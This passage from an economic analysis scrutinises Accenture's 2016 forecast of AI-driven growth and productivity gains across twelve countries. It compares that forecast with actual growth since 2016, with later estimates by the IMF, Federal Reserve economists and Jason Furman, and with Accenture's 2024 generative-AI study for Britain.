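| 47% | 20% | 25% | 3.5% |
| 9% | 20% | 25% | 0.7% |

Accenture's 35 percent gain for the United States requires AI to nearly double productivity in almost a quarter of all work. The 25 and 20 percent values are arbitrary, and the last row treats the 9 percent of jobs from Arntz and colleagues as a share of work, which is probably too low. But the inputs are multiplied together, so three cautious choices cut the gain from 35 percent to less than 1 percent.

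The method has weaknesses that could make its estimates too low. It counts improvements to existing tasks, so it misses new products and new kinds of work unless someone adds them separately. It also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, which could raise growth for much longer than a one-off improvement in office work. And the exposure estimate goes out of date when AI improves, as Accenture's jump from 47 to 82 percent suggests. These weaknesses don't make Accenture's figure more credible, because the report's appendix doesn't show how Accenture valued new products or whether it included faster research.

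## The results for twelve countries and growth since 2016

Purdy and Daugherty give two growth rates for each country in 2035, a baseline without AI and one with it. They also estimate how much AI would add to GVA that year and how much it would raise labour productivity.

| Country | Growth without AI (%) | Growth with AI (%) | Added GVA (US$ billion) | Productivity gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
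| United States | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8,305 | 35 |
| Finland | 2.1 | 4.1 | 104 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 3.9 | 814 | 25 |
| Sweden | 1.7 | 3.6 | 214 | 37 |
| Netherlands | 1.6 | 3.2 | 311 | 27 |
| Germany | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1,079 | 29 |
| Austria | 1.4 | 3.0 | 137 | 30 |
| France | 1.7 | 2.9 | 589 | 20 |
| Japan | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2,068 | 34 |
| Belgium | 1.6 | 2.7 | 93 | 17 |
| Spain | 1.7 | 2.5 | 189 | 11 |
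| Italy | 1.0 | 1.8 | 227 | 12 |

The twelve gains add up to US$14.1 trillion, and the United States accounts for 59 percent of that. The total matches the US$14 trillion in Accenture's 2017 study, so that study probably divided the same gain among industries.

### The reasons given for each country

Purdy and Daugherty attribute the American result to a strong entrepreneurial climate and advanced infrastructure. Britain has a large service sector whose office workers could use AI, along with strong pharmaceutical and aerospace industries. Germany has advanced manufacturing and Industry 4.0, a programme for connecting factory machines. Japan has sophisticated research networks, many patents, a long record in robotics and a large electronics industry. Italy, like Spain and Belgium, trails the leaders in technological maturity and public investment.

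Some of these explanations fit the numbers badly. Purdy and Daugherty expect Japan to benefit considerably from "additional innovation effects", but in their own figures innovation makes up 8 percent of Japan's gain, the smallest share among the twelve countries.

The report also says that most of Germany's gain will come from intelligent automation, while Britain's will come about equally from automation and augmentation. Yet automation accounts for 51 percent of the gain in both countries. These explanations look like commentary on each economy and probably played little part in the calculation, which relied on job mixes and the absorptive capacity index.

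Italy's growth rises by 0.8 percentage points, which the report describes as the smallest increase among the twelve countries. But Spain's growth rises by the same amount, and Spain gains less as a percentage of output. Purdy and Daugherty put Italy's gain at 15 percent of "current" GVA. The figure in the table is 12 percent because it is a share of Italy's larger economy in 2035.

In the country supplement, Purdy and Daugherty mistakenly print Finland's figures for the three channels (US$46 billion, 47 billion and 11 billion) under Germany as well. These add up to US$104 billion, about a tenth of the German total printed beside them. The main report has the correct German figures: US$545 billion from automation, 447 billion from augmentation and 87 billion from innovation.

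### Two headlines, one result

Growth at least doubles in five of the twelve countries: Japan, Germany, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. It nearly doubles in Finland, and rises by 77 percent in the United States and 56 percent in Britain.

Purdy and Daugherty don't publish an average, but the simple average of their growth rates for the twelve countries rises from about 1.7 to 3.2 percent. An average weighted by the size of each economy rises from 2.0 to 3.8 percent. "Double" is a fair rounding of either result for the group, but it doesn't describe what happens in most of the countries.

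The other headline, productivity up by as much as 40 percent, comes from the GVA figures for Sweden, where the added US$214 billion is 37 percent of the baseline US$576 billion. Because the model holds employment constant, productivity rises by the same percentage as GVA in all twelve countries.

The growth rates also contain much the same information, since 14 to 17 years at the higher rate would produce the gain in each of the twelve countries. The agreement between growth, output and productivity is therefore not further evidence for the size of the AI effect.

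### Growth since 2016

Ten years on, the baselines can be checked. They appear to be average growth rates for the whole period, not rates for 2035 alone. Purdy and Daugherty compare the American gain of US$8.3 trillion to the combined GVA of Japan, Germany and Sweden at the time of the report. Working back 20 years from those three countries' 2035 baselines, at the stated growth rates, gives US$8.4 trillion.

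The table below compares the baselines with average growth from 2017 to 2026, based on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025. The Swedish figure is an average of annual GDP growth. The others are approximate, because they combine the average contributions of domestic demand, stocks and trade. All the figures include projections for 2025 and 2026.

| Country | Accenture's baseline (%) | Average growth, 2017–2026 (%) |
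|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Sweden | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| France | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Germany | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Italy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Six of the eight countries grew more slowly than Accenture expected them to grow without any AI. Britain, Germany and Japan grew at about half the expected rate. Spain and Italy, for which Accenture projected the smallest gains from AI, grew at least as fast as expected.

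Newer data are unlikely to change these results much. If a country's growth in 2026 is one percentage point lower than the IMF projected, its ten-year average falls by only 0.1 points. Euronews' *IMF forecasts 3.1% global growth in 2026, with eurozone at 1.1%* (2026) reports a eurozone forecast close to the IMF's from a year earlier.

A baseline that is too high also inflates the dollar figures, because the modelled gain is a percentage of the baseline. With growth of 1.2 percent a year instead of 2.5, the British economy ends 2026 about 12 percent smaller than Accenture's baseline implies. Even if growth then returned to 2.5 percent, a 25 percent gain would be worth about US$716 billion in 2035, rather than the US$814 billion that ministers quoted.

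None of this shows that Accenture was wrong about AI, because the AI effect is the difference between two scenarios and only one of them can happen. Slow growth could mean that AI has added little, or that it has helped while other things held growth back.

Several shocks disrupted growth after 2016. Output in the G7 countries fell 4.2 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose 5.9 percent in 2021. Energy prices surged in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again in 2026. In October 2025 the IMF expected oil to average about $66 a barrel in 2026, but a year later its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed almost $96.

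The pandemic explains less of the shortfall than it seems to, at least for Sweden. Sweden's slump and rebound nearly cancel out, and its growth still averages about 1.4 percent without 2020 and 2021. Actual growth also includes any contribution from AI, so if that contribution was positive, growth without AI was even lower.

The AI effect is hard to test mainly because Purdy and Daugherty publish no year-by-year path for growth. Their numbers are consistent with the higher growth rates starting around 2019, and growth did not rise to those rates then. But they gave no start date, and a new technology can take a long time to affect the whole economy, so most of the gain could still come late.

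To reach the GVA that Accenture projects for 2035, the United States would need to grow about 6 percent a year from 2027 on, and Britain between 6 and 7 percent. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* projects growth of 1.5 percent for advanced economies in 2031, which is below even the average that Accenture projects without AI.

### Has AI raised productivity yet?

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly through spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that the boom in data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. He based the estimate on the Federal Reserve's main economic model.

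The boom in data-centre investment has raised American GDP by about 0.6 percent, including the effect of higher share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend. That is surprisingly little for one of the largest investment booms in peacetime American history. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American output.

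These effects differ from those in Accenture's model. Building a data centre adds to demand even if nobody uses it, whereas automation and augmentation are supposed to increase what an economy can produce. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity, which he believes AI is beginning to raise slightly, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman had estimated AI's contribution to productivity in an interview that Feng Difan (2026) published in Chinese as *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). American labour productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, or roughly 14 percent in all. He thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point of that total, which is about one-seventieth of the gain Accenture projected for 2035.

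He is much more hopeful about the future. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, because most companies have barely started using AI and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to benefit from it. Some firms are less productive for now because the people they hired to experiment with AI have produced little so far. His forecast adds one percentage point to annual growth, half of what Accenture projected for the United States.

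Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had only small effects on overall productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the change to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, partly because the models are improving so quickly.

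In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford AI expert's view that the gains had already begun, with the economy entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while firms spend time and money learning to use a technology and climbing once they have learned.

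The J-curve plausibly explains why gains might be delayed, and it fits Furman's description of firms that are still experimenting. But one good year is weak evidence, since productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD whom Feng also interviewed, said productivity growth had slowed again by July 2026. He calculated that TFP had not driven the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that TFP was falling in 2026.

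Mihov concludes that there has been no AI miracle. His calculation can't rule out a smaller effect, because growth accounting attributes part of AI's contribution to capital when firms buy more servers and software. But an effect as large as Accenture projected would be hard to miss, and none of these economists has found one.

### Accenture's second forecast for Britain

Accenture's *Generating growth* (2024) again covers the British economy, but considers only generative AI. It projects that the technology could add up to £736 billion to annual GDP in 2038, a gain of 23 percent. Average annual growth from 2023 to 2038 would be 3.0 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

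The 2016 and 2024 forecasts both predicted that AI would add 1.4 percentage points to British growth, although they have different end years and cover different kinds of AI, and one measures GVA while the other measures GDP. In the 2016 forecast, growth rose from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. The 2024 forecast started from a much lower baseline, which Accenture took from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

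The lower baseline makes the same increase sound more impressive. The 2016 report projected that AI could raise Britain's growth rate by just over half, while Accenture's 2024 press release was titled *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth*. The new baseline is more realistic than the old one, but still above the 1.2 percent that Britain has averaged since 2016.

The later study is better documented. Accenture's researchers sorted 19,000 work tasks by whether they involve language and whether AI could automate or assist with them. They used published experiments to estimate the time saved, then modelled how workers might move into other jobs.

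Accenture and Frontier Economics also published three scenarios. In the "aggressive" scenario, companies adopt AI quickly but workers' skills don't match the new jobs, and unemployment may rise. In the "cautious" one, companies spread adoption over 15 years, with less unemployment but possibly worse jobs. The headline figures come from the "people-centric" scenario, in which displaced workers move smoothly into good jobs and unemployment doesn't rise. Accenture also recommends this approach to its clients.

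Accenture warns that Britain could miss out on up to £485 billion of the gain. If that is an annual figure for 2038, like the £736 billion, the remaining gain would be about £251 billion, or 8 percent of GDP. The 2016 report did not give such a range.

The country results changed far more than the British one did:

| Country | Gain in GVA in 2035, all AI (2016 study, %) | Gain in GDP in 2038, generative AI (2024 study, %) |
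|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 18 |
| Japan | 34 | 20 |
| Germany | 29 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 25 | 23 |
| France | 20 | 21 |
| Italy | 12 | 20 |

The United States went from the largest gain of these six to the smallest, and Italy's gain rose by two thirds. Accenture now ranks Britain first because services and office work make up so much of its economy. Some of the change must come from the technology, since a language model helps a law firm more than a car factory. But the reversal also suggests that the 2016 ranking depended heavily on how Accenture built its model and was not a sound basis for planning.

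### The IMF's estimate for Europe

Economists at the IMF expect much less, at least in the near term. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) use Acemoglu's method to estimate that AI will raise TFP by about 1.1 percent in total over five years, on average across 31 countries.

A cumulative 1.1 percent is about 0.2 percentage points a year. If investment raises the capital stock in line with output, output per worker would grow about 0.3 points a year faster. In Accenture's 2016 figures, AI adds an average of 1.4 points a year to growth in the ten European countries.

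The comparison is rough, because the IMF figure covers the next few years and Accenture's is for an economy that has fully absorbed AI. Acemoglu's method also leaves out new industries and faster research. Misch and colleagues assume that AI's abilities stay fixed for five years, which already looks too cautious given how much models have improved since the paper came out in April 2025.

The gains vary a great deal across the 44 scenarios. Norway's gain, the largest in the median scenario, ranges from almost nothing to 5.1 percent. If licensing rules, privacy law and the EU's AI Act halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover, Europe would lose over 30 percent of its gain.

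The IMF study also casts some doubt on Accenture's absorptive capacity index. Misch and colleagues found that, across European countries and industries, high wages explained past AI adoption better than digitalisation or workers' education did. Firms adopt AI where it saves them the most money. Rich northern countries would do well on either theory, so Accenture could have correctly ranked Sweden above Spain for the wrong reason.

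The gap between the two institutions' estimates narrows over a longer period. In a blog post that November, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), the same economists wrote that AI could add about 1 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth, counting its effect on the creation of new commercial knowledge. They expect substantial but smaller gains in Europe.
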